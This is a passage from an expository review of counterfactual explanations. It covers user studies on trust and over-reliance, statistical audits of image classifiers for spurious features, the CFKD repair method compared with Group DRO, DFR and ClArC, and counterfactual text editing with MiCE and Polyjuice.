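Players who received counterfactuals scored higher and were better at identifying which plants mattered, and the UFCE group scored higher than the DiCE group. But the three groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the statement "I trust the predictions of the AlienNutriSolver" (p = 0.951). The paper's abstract says that UFCE improves trust, based on five questions that only the two groups with suggestions answered. UFCE players were more confident in the suggestions (3.95 against 3.57 out of 5, p = 0.04) and felt less unsafe relying on them (2.14 against 2.87, p = 0.009). The other three questions showed no significant difference. A cautious correction for testing five questions would require a p-value below 0.01, which only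 the safety result meets.

The game also gives players no reason to distrust the system's predictions. The same model predicts whether a diet is healthy and determines the alien's health, so its predictions can't be wrong within the game. A player may find a suggestion unhelpful or too expensive, but it is impossible to over-rely on the predictions.

### Rejecting wrong outputs

To measure over-reliance, researchers have to show people wrong outputs. Lee and Chew (2023) did this in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* with seven therapists and ten people without medical training. Participants watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. They judged how far each patient could move the arm and whether the patient compensated with other parts of the body, for example by leaning. They first judged from the video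 alone, then saw a neural network's output and could revise their answer.

Each person worked under two conditions, in random order. In one, a chart showed the three features that contributed most to the output. In the other, the same chart came with counterfactuals in words, such as how much smaller two joint angles would have to be for the network to change its score. The researchers chose eight cases for each condition so that the network was right in three and wrong in five.

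When people also saw counterfactuals, they accepted fewer of the network's wrong outputs, but they rejected more of its right ones:

| Change with counterfactuals | Therapists | Laypeople | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong outputs accepted | 11 of 35 | 28 of 50 | 39 of 85 |
| More right outputs rejected | 6 of 21 | 4 of 30 | 10 of 51 |
| Net gain in right decisions | 5 of 56 | 24 of 80 | 29 of 136 |

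Lee and Chew say in their abstract that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance on wrong outputs by 21%. That figure is the net gain in right decisions (29 out of 136). Over-reliance fell by more, since people accepted wrong outputs in 39 fewer of 85 cases, a drop of 46 percentage points. But they also rejected right outputs 20 percentage points more often.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the network is wrong. If the same two percentages applied to a system that is right in 80 cases out of 100, people would reject about 9 more of its 20 wrong outputs and about 16 more of its 80 right ones, so they would make 7 fewer right decisions in total. On these figures, counterfactuals help only if the system is right less than 70% of the time, or less than 52% for the therapists alone. The therapists became 31 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong output and 29 points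 less likely to accept a right one, which looks much more like general distrust than a better ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. The laypeople did get better at telling them apart, becoming 56 points less likely to accept a wrong output and 13 points less likely to accept a right one.

These limits are very rough because the experiment had so few participants, and people might reject fewer outputs if they saw the system succeed more often. But the calculation matters because the cases in the experiment were far from typical of the network's performance. On the full set of videos, the network achieved F1 scores of 0.93 for range of movement and 0.79 for compensation (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is the best score). A clinic using it would presumably see a much smaller proportion of wrong outputs than the experiment's five out of eight.

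Participants rated their trust at 73.78 out of 100 with the chart alone and at 45.20 with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew point out that the lower rating is closer to the network's success rate of 37.5% in the experiment. Counterfactuals may have helped participants judge the network better, but participants may also have given lower ratings because they disliked using that version. They found it less useful and more frustrating, and they took 75 seconds per decision instead of 57. Even with counterfactuals, both therapists and laypeople performed worse when the network's output was wrong than they had with the video alone.

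Srinivasan and Thomason tried a more direct way of raising doubts. In their experiments, people answered 30 questions with a simulated AI assistant. For each one, they gave an initial answer, saw the assistant's answer and confidence, made a final decision, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Some participants were laypeople answering science questions, and others were doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. The doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

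To reduce over-reliance, Srinivasan and Thomason added counter-explanations, a sentence or two written by a language model on why the assistant's answer might be wrong. They report that showing these only when a person's trust was above 8 reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10% to 23% and made decisions more accurate. Showing them all the time helped less. With an overconfident assistant, people who always saw counter-explanations did worse at moments of high trust than people who never saw any.

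Unlike a counterfactual explanation, a counter-explanation gives reasons to doubt the answer. A doctor could learn from a counterfactual that the model would have diagnosed pneumonia if the fever had been higher, and still have no reason to doubt its actual diagnosis. The experiments therefore do not show that counterfactuals reduce over-reliance. They do suggest that the timing of an explanation matters, but earlier counter-explanations may have changed when people reported high trust, so the high-trust moments in the two groups may not be equivalent. The benefits were smaller across all the questions where people initially disagreed with the assistant.

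The method would be difficult to use in a clinic. It requires an estimate of how much the doctor trusts the system, and the researchers' attempts to infer this from her earlier decisions worked poorly. Participants also learned the correct diagnosis immediately after each case, which doctors seldom do.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Measure | Comparison | Wrong outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
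| Röber and colleagues | Choosing the model over oneself | No explanation | Not visible when people chose | Reliance rose with intervals only |
| Le and colleagues | Trust questionnaire | No explanation or confidence figures | Not part of the task | Trust rose |
| Suffian and colleagues | Agreement that one trusts the predictions | No explanation or help | None possible | No difference in trust |
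| Lee and Chew | Accepting outputs, and a trust rating | Feature attributions | Five in eight | Reliance and trust fell |
| Srinivasan and Thomason | Changing to the assistant's answer | Answer with a confidence figure | About one in three | Over-reliance fell with counter-explanations |

These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different kinds of trust. Le and colleagues asked people how they felt about a model after giving some of them much more information about it than others. Röber and colleagues asked people to delegate a task. *Show me the evidence* (2026) counts both delegating inappropriately and accepting incorrect outputs as over-reliance, but someone can be good at one of these decisions and bad at the other. A doctor deciding whether to accept a classifier's output can compare it with the mole in front of her. To decide in advance whether the classifier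 should handle all moles of a certain kind, she needs to know how well it usually performs on them.

Results also depend on the comparison group. People given a counterfactual may trust a system more than people given no explanation, just because they know more about it. Lee and Chew's participants already had a chart of the important features, so the counterfactuals gave them more numbers to check against the video. Checking these numbers may have helped them notice conflicts between the output and the patient's actual movement. Players of the alien game had nothing comparable to check.

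Some of the reduction in over-reliance may simply come from spending more time on each decision. Srinivasan and Thomason found that a forced ten-second pause also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, even though it gave people no new information. Lee and Chew's participants spent 18 seconds longer on each decision when they saw counterfactuals. To separate the effect of time from that of the counterfactuals, a third condition would have to show the chart alone and make people wait just as long. If they rejected as many wrong outputs as people who saw counterfactuals, a clinic could use a pause instead.

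Differences between people may also account for some of the variation. The untrained participants in the stroke experiment gained much more from counterfactuals than the therapists did. In the house-price experiment, men made larger errors than women and chose the model less often, and none of the background information Röber and colleagues collected explained why.

### Trust based on an audit

A doctor could trust a classifier because someone has examined a sample of its decisions, much as she trusts a thermometer that a laboratory has tested, rather than judge it from the explanations of her own cases. Suppose an auditor draws 300 photographs at random from those a hospital took last year and computes a counterfactual for each. Experts describe how each counterfactual differs from the original, and the auditor counts how many change an illegitimate feature, meaning one that should have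 no influence on the diagnosis, such as the purple surgical ink that affected an earlier skin-cancer classifier.

If the system's output depends on ink in 6 of the 300 photographs, the best estimate for all the hospital's photographs is 2%, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of about 0.9% to 4.3%. If it depends on ink in none of them, the true share may still be above zero but is unlikely to be above 1%. With a true share of 1%, the chance of drawing 300 photographs without a case would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This upper bound is roughly inversely proportional to the sample size, so the auditor would need about 3,000 photographs without a case to lower it to 0.1%.

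The hospital should decide what share it will tolerate before it sees the result. With a limit of 5%, it could accept the classifier with six cases, because the whole interval lies below the limit. With a limit of 3%, it would need a larger sample. It has to measure the classifier's accuracy separately, because a classifier can use only legitimate features and still weigh them badly, and one that responds to ink may give the right answer for most photographs with ink.

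An audit can also show users when not to follow a system. In the example with 100 yes-or-no questions, suppose 15 of the cases are photographs that an old camera tinted pink, and the tint causes the classifier to get 12 of them wrong. It makes its other 8 errors on the remaining 85 photographs. A doctor who follows every output gets 80 right. If the auditor tells her to reverse the output for the old camera, she gets 12 of the tinted photographs and 77 of the others right, for a total of 89. In practice, she would examine those patients herself or take new photographs. Either way, she doesn't have to spot the classifier's errors one at a time, which participants in the experiments found difficult. None of those experiments tested whether people would follow such an instruction, so its effect on reliance is unknown.

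### What the sample leaves out

The calculation applies only to photographs for which the explainer finds a counterfactual. Suppose the auditor had to draw 400 photographs to obtain 300 counterfactuals, 6 of which showed that the decision depended on ink. The decisions on the other 100 photographs might all depend on illegitimate features, or none of them might. The share of all 400 decisions that depend on illegitimate features is therefore between 6 and 106 out of 400, or 1.5% to 26.5%, before any allowance for chance. An auditor who reports only the 2% (6 of 300) has assumed, without evidence, that the photographs without a counterfactual resemble the rest.

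A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reveal faults that involve changes the explainer can't draw. If it can't remove ink, for example, none of its counterfactuals will reveal a reliance on ink, however large the sample. The auditor needs other methods to look for such faults, such as the physical test with surgical ink.

An explainer that can remove ink may still find another change first. If it produces only one counterfactual per photograph and that one lightens the mole, removing the ink instead might also have changed the decision. The count of six would then be too low, and the auditor could correct it only by removing the ink separately from every photograph that shows it. She should also allow for experts missing some illegitimate changes. If they notice only 80% of them, the upper bound after 300 photographs without a case rises from 1% to about 1.2%.

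A low overall share can also hide a serious fault in a small group. If 5% of the patients have dark skin, a random sample of 300 contains about 15 of them. Even if the auditor finds no illegitimate counterfactuals among those 15, the upper bound on the group's share is still 18%. She can sample more photographs of these patients and report their results separately, but only if she decides in advance which groups to examine.

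The sample also describes the classifier only under last year's conditions. A retrained model needs a new audit, and an old model in a new clinic may need one too. Suppose that 12 of the 300 photographs (4%) showed ink and that removing it changed the decision in six of them (2% of the sample). If another clinic marks the skin of 40% of its patients, it could expect removing ink to change the same classifier's decision in 20% of its photographs. The auditor can also report the share of decisions that changed among photographs with ink, here 50%, which such a clinic can multiply by its own rate of marking. But 12 photographs are too few for a precise forecast, since the 95% interval for that share runs from about 25% to 75%.

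## Repairing an image classifier with counterfactuals

An auditor who finds that a classifier relies on a spurious feature can warn its users, but the developer usually wants to fix it. Counterfactuals can help by providing new training images. Suppose an explainer turns a photograph of a blond woman into one of a blond man, and the classifier wrongly stops calling the person blond. Once someone labels the new image as blond, the developer can use it for training.

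*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders et al., 2023) presents a repair method built on this idea, called CFKD. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer et al., 2025) compares CFKD with other repair methods on five data sets. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) extends the comparison to nine settings.

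### One round of CFKD

Blond men are rare in the CelebA photographs, so a classifier trained to recognise blond hair learns to rely partly on sex. Suppose its 800 training pictures show 392 blond women, 392 dark-haired men, eight blond men and eight dark-haired women. A classifier that used only sex would get 98% of them right.

CFKD needs this classifier, its training pictures, an explainer and a teacher, who may be a person or a program. For a photograph of a blond woman, the explainer searches for a similar picture that the classifier labels "not blond". The teacher compares the two pictures and judges whether the hair has changed, since hair should decide the class. If the hair is now dark, the counterfactual is true, and its correct label is "not blond". If the explainer has removed the woman's make-up but left her hair blond, the counterfactual is false and keeps the label "blond".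 The developer adds the counterfactual to the training data with its correct label, does the same for the other photographs, and retrains the classifier. The cycle then repeats with new counterfactuals for the retrained classifier.

The teacher has to recognise blond hair, but she doesn't have to know that sex is the problem or name what changed. In the examples Bender and colleagues published in 2025, the first counterfactuals added or removed make-up, and the explainer changed the hair colour only after retraining.

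Suppose the explainer finds a counterfactual for each of the 392 blond women, and 300 of them show blond men while 92 show dark-haired men. If the developer adds only the 300 false counterfactuals, the dataset contains 308 blond men instead of eight, and men make up 44% of the blond people instead of 2%. Sex now predicts hair colour poorly, so the classifier has to use the hair itself. If she adds all the counterfactuals, and those generated for the dark-haired men split in the same proportions, the dataset also gains 92 blond women, and men make up 39% of the blond people.

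The 2025 paper is inconsistent about which counterfactuals to add. In the text, Bender and colleagues add all of them, each with the label that follows from the teacher's judgement, as in the 2023 version, but their algorithm box adds only the false ones. Delzer and Bender also add only the false ones, because true counterfactuals mostly belong to groups that are already large. This holds while the classifier relies mainly on sex. Dark hair alone would not change its decision about a blond woman, so a true counterfactual has to turn her into a dark-haired man. But once the classifier has begun to use hair, the explainer can also produce dark-haired women, who are rare in this example and therefore worth keeping.

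The developer also has to decide how far past the decision boundary the explainer should go. Adding a picture right on the boundary to the training data changes the classifier little. In 2023, Bender and colleagues therefore continued each search until the classifier gave the new class a probability of 0.8. Going further would produce more serious errors to learn from, but the picture would resemble the original photograph less.

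### Why validation accuracy can't choose the model

Every round of CFKD produces a new classifier, and the developer has to decide which one to keep. Developers usually choose the one with the highest accuracy on validation data, which are pictures set aside from training. But these pictures normally come from the same source as the training data and contain the same correlation.

Validation accuracy can be misleading, as the artificial squares dataset shows. The brightness of the square determines the class, but the brightness of the background also matched the class in 98% of the training and validation pictures. Delzer and Bender report that the uncorrected classifier got 97.5% of the 200 validation pictures right, but only 51.1% of a test set in which background and class were unrelated. The published figures imply that its five validation errors included all four pictures in which the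 background did not match the class.

To detect this, a tester can divide the pictures into four groups, one for each combination of class and spurious feature, and measure the accuracy in each:

Average group accuracy = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) / 4

Worst group accuracy = the smallest of a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄

On the test set, the worst-group accuracy for the squares was 1.8%. The classifier was almost always right when the background matched the class and almost always wrong when it didn't, so its average accuracy was near 50%.

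Both measures require labels for the spurious feature and enough pictures in every group. The validation set for the squares had only two pictures in each of the small groups, so one more correct answer in one of those groups would raise the average group accuracy by 12.5 points.

CFKD instead uses feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals of validation pictures that the teacher accepts as true:

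Feedback accuracy = accepted counterfactuals / all counterfactuals judged

If the explainer changes the hair in 20 of 200 counterfactuals before retraining and in 170 of 200 afterwards, the feedback accuracy rises from 10% to 85%. The developer then has some reason to think that the classifier now relies on hair.

Bender and colleagues tested the measure in 2023 on faces whose overall brightness matched the hair colour in every training picture. As the repair progressed, feedback accuracy and accuracy on unbiased faces both rose, while validation accuracy fell. In a second test, on images of bowel cancer tissue, feedback accuracy peaked in the same round as accuracy on unbiased data, but validation accuracy did not.

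Feedback accuracy depends on which features the explainer can change. If it can change hair but not sex, the teacher will accept every counterfactual, even if the classifier uses both. Feedback accuracy also doesn't measure how well the classifier recognises the right feature. A classifier that uses only hair might still mistake light brown for blond.

### Four other repair methods

The main alternatives to CFKD require group labels, which record for each picture both its class and its value of the spurious feature.

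Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) gives more weight in training to the groups on which the classifier does worst. It can also favour small groups by adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n pictures, where C is a constant that the developer chooses. The addition for a group of eight pictures is then seven times that for a group of 392. A large network may memorise the eight pictures, so Group DRO needs strong limits on the network's weights.

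Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer of the network, using the same number of pictures from every group. It assumes that the earlier layers have already learned to detect hair and that the last layer merely gives sex too much weight. The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set, so if there are only eight blond men, the set can contain at most 32 pictures, eight from each of the four groups.

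The other two methods belong to a family called Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. They look for a direction v in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the spurious feature. P-ClArC then replaces the representation x of every picture with

x − v(v · x) + v(v · z)

where v has length 1 and z is the average representation of pictures without the spurious feature. Suppose that a representation consists of two numbers, 2 for blondness and 3 for maleness, and that the average woman has −1 for maleness. The new representation is (2, −1), and it would have been the same for any other value of maleness. The later layers can no longer use sex. But if the direction that the method finds for sex also contains some information about hair, P-ClArC removes part of what the classifier needs.

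RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to changes along v, and the developer must choose the penalty's weight. Delzer and Bender searched values from 0.1 to 10 million and found that small changes in the settings could greatly change the result.

### Results in nine settings

Delzer and Bender trained one network for each setting and tried to repair it with all five methods. Except for the follicles, each data set had 1,000 pictures, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric settings, the spurious feature matched the class in 98% of the pictures. In the asymmetric settings, it was evenly divided in one class, but 98% of the other class had the same value. The four rival methods received the true group labels. The average group accuracies on test data, in per cent, were:

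| Setting | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling with tag, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling with tag, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
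| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD was best in six of the nine settings and second in two. Its advantage is clearest for blond hair, where none of the other methods improved the classifier by more than 2.4 points.

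CFKD did less well on worst-group accuracy, where it was best in only four of the nine settings. Across all nine, its worst-group accuracy averaged 63%, compared with 61% for RR-ClArC, whereas their average group accuracies were 84% and 79%. On symmetric Camelyon17, CFKD's worst-group accuracy was 45.9%, behind Group DRO (53.9%), P-ClArC (62.6%) and RR-ClArC (68.7%). For a cancer classifier, worst-group accuracy may matter more than the average, because the patients in the worst group are those it is most likely to misclassify.

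CFKD did not improve the classifier on asymmetric Camelyon17, a version with equal numbers of healthy samples from two hospitals but 98% of the tumour samples from one of them. Average accuracy stayed at 75.4%, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The methods that need less computation did much better. DFR had the highest average accuracy, and Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 75.6%.

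Delzer and Bender examined the counterfactuals from the failed repair but couldn't find the cause. The pictures looked realistic to them. Some showed altered cells, and others had an altered colour cast. Without training in pathology, they couldn't judge whether the teacher had labelled them correctly. They tried several settings of the explainer, but generating the pictures took too much computing for a systematic search. A developer with the same problem would need enough tumour samples from the second hospital to discover that the repair had failed.

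### The follicle classifier

The follicle data set is the only one of these in which nobody added or strengthened the correlation. To test whether a chemical harms fertility, toxicologists count the follicles in the ovaries of rats whose mothers received it. They distinguish primordial follicles, which have one layer of granulosa cells around the egg, from growing ones, which have more. Growing follicles are usually larger. Of the 1,507 follicles, 776 are small and primordial and 459 are large and growing, so a program that classified them by size alone would get 82% right.

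Counterfactuals had already helped to find this fault. In 2023, Bender and colleagues examined heatmaps of a follicle detector and saw that it did not use the expected cells, but could not tell what it used instead. They then trained a classifier on the detected follicles, and its counterfactuals were simply larger or smaller follicles. After three rounds, with a person judging 100 counterfactuals in each, the explainer began to remove granulosa cells when it turned a growing follicle into a primordial one. The researchers had no unbiased follicle data at the time, so they could not measure whether the classifier had become more accurate.

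The later papers do give figures, but their starting points differ. In 2025, Bender and colleagues reported that CFKD raised average group accuracy from 65.9% to 83.9%. Delzer and Bender give the same final result but a starting point of 72.5%, so the improvement is about 11 points instead of 18. DFR reached 73.3% in the first paper and 82.7% in the second. The reason for these differences is unclear.

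In the newer figures, CFKD leads DFR by only 1.2 points. The test set contains about 150 follicles, and only a dozen of them are small growing ones if the proportions match the full data. Classifying one or two of these differently could reverse the order. The follicle experiment is therefore good evidence that CFKD can repair a naturally occurring fault, but poor evidence that it does so better than DFR.

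### What the teacher and the rivals knew

In nearly all these experiments, the teacher was an oracle, a second network that had learned the same task from data without the spurious correlation. Such an oracle can judge thousands of counterfactuals consistently, but a developer who needs CFKD doesn't have one. As Bender and colleagues pointed out in 2023, anyone who has unbiased data should train the classifier directly on that data.

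The experiments therefore show what CFKD can do with a well-informed teacher. A person is probably just as good as the oracle at recognising a smile or blond hair, where the oracle was right in only 91% of the unbiased test pictures in 2023. But a synthetic picture of a tissue sample may show cells that a pathologist has never seen and can't classify.

There is little evidence from human teachers. In 2023, Bender and colleagues found that a human teacher produced results similar to the oracle's on the faces with altered brightness. In 2025, they tested a human teacher only on the squares, with a much weaker correlation (0.6, compared with 0.96 in the main experiments). After one round, the human teacher had improved the classifier, but less than the oracle had. Neither test shows how accurate a medical classifier becomes when a medical expert corrects it.

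The 2025 experiment on the squares also included a random teacher, which kept or discarded each counterfactual with equal probability. With this teacher, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. Bender and colleagues conclude that CFKD's benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and not from the extra pictures alone. This is reasonable, but the random teacher also added mislabelled pictures to the training data, because some of those it kept showed a square whose brightness had really changed.

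A better control would have the oracle label the same number of realistic pictures, generated without regard to the classifier's weaknesses. If retraining on these worked just as well, the developer would not need counterfactuals. CFKD also improved classifiers whose training data contained no deliberate correlation. The 2025 paper attributes this to the removal of other, unknown spurious features, but the additional correctly labelled data could also explain it. The closest comparison in the paper is with DiffAug, which uses the same diffusion model to alter training pictures without regard to the classifier, but also without the oracle's judgements. DiffAug raised the average group accuracy from 51.1% to 54.9% on the squares and from 51.3% to 63.1% on the smiles, and did not change it on the other three data sets.

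The rival methods had an advantage too, because they received perfect group labels, which developers often have to infer in practice. Delzer and Bender tried to infer them with SpRAy, a program that sorts a classifier's heatmaps into clusters so that an expert can label a whole cluster at once. SpRAy worked well for the squares, but for blond hair it produced no usable labels and often grouped the faces by background colour. With the inferred labels, RR-ClArC's result on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below that of the uncorrected classifier.

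The experiments put the rival methods at a disadvantage in two other ways. DFR should use pictures unseen in training, but here it had to reuse training pictures. In most settings, the network had already memorised all 32 of them, so the last layer had almost nothing left to learn. The developers of the rival methods also had to choose among many versions by average group accuracy on the tiny validation sets. With inferred labels on the smiling faces, they chose an RR-ClArC version that scored 57.0%, although another of the top 20 candidates would have roughly matched the 68.7% scored with true labels. The oracle helped select CFKD's model, and a fairer comparison would have used it to select the rival methods' models too.

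CFKD also differs from the rival methods in the labour it requires. Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals for every training and validation picture, or up to 4,000. At five seconds each, a person would need more than five hours to judge them all. If she already knew that sex was the spurious feature, she could label it in all 1,000 original photographs in under an hour and a half and use one of the rival methods. CFKD saves work when nobody knows which feature to label. In 2023, Bender and colleagues also tested a quicker procedure, in which the teacher sees clusters of similar counterfactuals and marks whole clusters as false. On the faces with altered brightness, it worked about as well as judging pictures one at a time.

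### One research group

The 2026 paper isn't an independent replication, although its title describes it as a reproducibility study. Sidney Bender is an author of all three CFKD papers, and Ole Delzer of the last two. The CFKD results are identical to the decimal place in the five settings that the 2025 and 2026 papers share, which suggests they come from the same runs. The 2026 paper does add four settings, including the one where CFKD failed, and reports that failure openly.

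No independent replication appears to have been published by October 2026. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, the paper on codes with separate concepts, uses CFKD but adapts it to a faster explainer rather than repeating the earlier experiments. An independent group would ideally train several networks per data set. Delzer and Bender trained only one, so their results don't show how much the outcome would vary with a different random start.

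### The choice of explainer

CFKD can only correct errors that the explainer finds. In 2025, Bender and colleagues repeated the repair with four explainers on the symmetric settings and measured the average group accuracy afterwards:

| Data set | Uncorrected | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 88.1 | 94.5 |
| Smiling with tag | 51.4 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
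| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 78.7 |

SCE, which smooths the classifier before searching, was the only explainer that helped on all three data sets. ACE did equally well on the smiling faces, where the tag is small, but it had no effect on the other two. With DiME and FastDiME, the repair made the Camelyon17 classifier worse.

The same group had measured this in another way when they introduced SCE. Their measure, gain, is the share of the classifier's errors that the repair removes:

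Gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / error rate before

Both accuracies are measured on test data without the spurious correlation. For the squares in the table, SCE raises the accuracy by 43.4 points from 51.1%. The initial error rate is 48.9%, so the gain is 89%. For Camelyon17, the gain is 52%. This measure makes it easier to compare classifiers that start at different accuracies, because a rise from 90% to 95% removes half of the errors, while a rise from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth.

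In the SCE paper, Bender and colleagues reported gains of 93.4% on the squares, 69.6% on the smiling faces with the tag and 22.0% on Camelyon17. The gain on the faces fell to 30.9% when a vision transformer replaced the usual network. A high flip rate did not guarantee a useful repair. DiME changed the decision for 93% of the Camelyon17 pictures, but retraining on the results slightly increased the number of errors (a gain of −3.8%). SCE changed the fewest decisions but produced the largest gain.

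They also measured the gain on the squares after removing one part of SCE at a time. Without smoothing it was zero, and without the diffusion model it was 32.8%. Without the part that makes the second counterfactual differ from the first, it was still 89.9%. The last result is unsurprising, because the data set has one known spurious feature and a single kind of counterfactual is enough to reveal it. Variety should matter more for a classifier with several faults, but none of these experiments deliberately included more than one.

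The SCE paper reports a gain of −3.3% for FastDiME on the squares, whereas the figures in the table above imply a gain of 76%. The two experiments may have used different settings, and the classifier in the SCE paper was pretrained on other images. Even so, such a large difference between results from one research group is a reason not to rely on the exact ranking of the explainers.

### When another remedy is better

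CFKD needs a diffusion model, a good explainer and thousands of judgements, and it took the most computing of the five methods. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (October 2026) reports that the speed and quality of the explainers have limited what CFKD can achieve in practice. A developer who already knows the spurious feature would do better with a simpler method. She can crop a corner tag out of every photograph, or swap the backgrounds directly if the scenery is the problem, as in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026).

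Reweighting is the natural choice when she has group labels and a reasonable number of pictures in every group. DFR usually finishes within a few passes through its small training set, and it almost matched CFKD on the follicles, where it had 93 pictures per group instead of eight. In earlier studies that reported good results for DFR and Group DRO, even the small groups had several hundred pictures. If she can't spare any pictures that the classifier hasn't already seen, Group DRO is probably the better of the two, because it can adjust the whole network. Neither method works if a group is empty, but CFKD still does, at least for simple features like a tag or a background, because the explainer can create the missing combination.

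New data are better still if the missing combination exists and somebody can collect it. A hospital in a situation like the asymmetric Camelyon17 example could ask the second hospital for 100 tumour samples. Real samples don't depend on what a diffusion model can generate, and the pathologist who diagnosed the patients has already labelled them. The developer should keep some to test whichever repair she chooses. With 50 test samples, the margin of error for that group's accuracy would be about 14 percentage points either way, which is wide but still narrow enough to distinguish a worst-group accuracy of 36% from one of 76%.

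A different model is worth trying when the current one was trained from scratch on few images. In 2025, Bender and colleagues also tested UNI, a large pretrained pathology network, on symmetric Camelyon17. With only a new final layer, UNI reached an average group accuracy of 70.6% before any repair, compared with 55.3% for the small network. Retraining all of UNI on the biased data lowered this to 67.9%, so developers who switch to such a model should change as little of it as possible. But switching did not remove the fault. UNI with the new final layer reached 73.6% after DFR and 75.2% after CFKD, both below the 78.7% that the small network reached after CFKD.

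## Counterfactuals for language models

A counterfactual for a text classifier is an edited text that receives a different label. Suppose that a classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative ones. An explainer might make any of these edits to a short review:

| Version | Text | Classifier | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A clever romantic film that I enjoyed from start to finish. | Positive | Positive |
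| Minimal edit | A clever romantic film that I endured from start to finish. | Negative | Negative |
| Excessive edit | A dull, badly acted mess that made me leave after an hour. | Negative | Negative |
| Edit that exposes a fault | A clever horror film that I enjoyed from start to finish. | Negative | Positive |

All three edits flip the decision, but they are not equally informative. The minimal edit shows that the classifier responds to "enjoyed". The excessive edit changes so much that a reader can't tell which change mattered. The last edit shows that the classifier treats horror as a sign of a negative review, even when the review praises the film.

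Searching for such edits is hard. An explainer can raise an income by £1 or a pixel value by a hundredth at a time until the decision changes, but it can't change text in such small steps because there is no word halfway between "enjoyed" and "endured". Trying every possibility would take far too long. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a 230-word review has almost 7 million versions that differ in one word and about 24 trillion that differ in two. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to how much it changes the meaning. The usual measure, edit distance, is the smallest number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced, so replacing "enjoyed" with "liked" counts as much as replacing it with "endured".

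A user can also ask a language model to write a counterfactual for its own decision, which loan models and image classifiers can't do.

### Editing text with a second model

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, trained a separate language model as an editor. Their method hides the words in each training text that most affect the classifier's output, according to its gradient, and puts the text's label in front. The editor is trained to fill the gaps, so it learns which words go with which label. To explain a decision, MiCE puts the opposite label in front of the text, hides part of the text, and has the editor fill the gaps in 15 ways. It repeats this with different amounts of hidden text, looking for the smallest amount that flips the decision. If no version flips it, MiCE continues from the three most promising ones.

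MiCE flipped the decision for all 5,000 film reviews in the test and changed 17% of the words on average. Without the labels, it changed 37%. Multiple-choice questions about a passage were harder, and MiCE flipped 92% of the answers by changing a third of the words. Ross and colleagues also checked the fluency of the edited texts by comparing how well another language model could predict the words before and after editing, and found little difference.

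The edits revealed that the classifier could give a numerical rating more weight than the rest of a review. One review praised a film's characters and acting and ended with "7/10". When MiCE changed only the rating, to 4/10, the classifier labelled the review negative. Ross and colleagues then examined 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review. To make reviews negative, MiCE had removed ratings such as 10/10 and 8/10 far more often than their frequency in the reviews would predict. A rating is probably good evidence of whether the reviewer liked the film, but a classifier that ignores the rest of the text will fail on reviews without ratings. The 902 edits don't show how often this classifier ignores the text, because the researchers selected them to find simple faults. A developer could measure this by changing only the ratings in a new sample of reviews.

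MiCE takes about 15 seconds per review and needs access to the classifier's gradients. Its edits may also include unnecessary changes. Restoring the original words one at a time, as DiCE does with numerical features, would remove some of these changes.

Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) built *Polyjuice*, an editor that works without the classifier, by training the language model GPT-2 on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. The user can choose a type of change, such as negation or deletion, and mark where it should go. For example, "It is great for kids" might become "It is not great for kids" or "It is great for no one". The program discards edits that are much less probable than the original according to GPT-2. Across three tasks, crowd workers judged that between 76% and 86% of the remaining edits were probably written by native speakers.

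These edits explain a particular classifier only once someone runs it on them. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes selecting the edits that change the classifier's prediction most. Edits that don't change the prediction can also be informative. If the label stays positive when "great for kids" becomes "scary for kids", the classifier has missed an important change.

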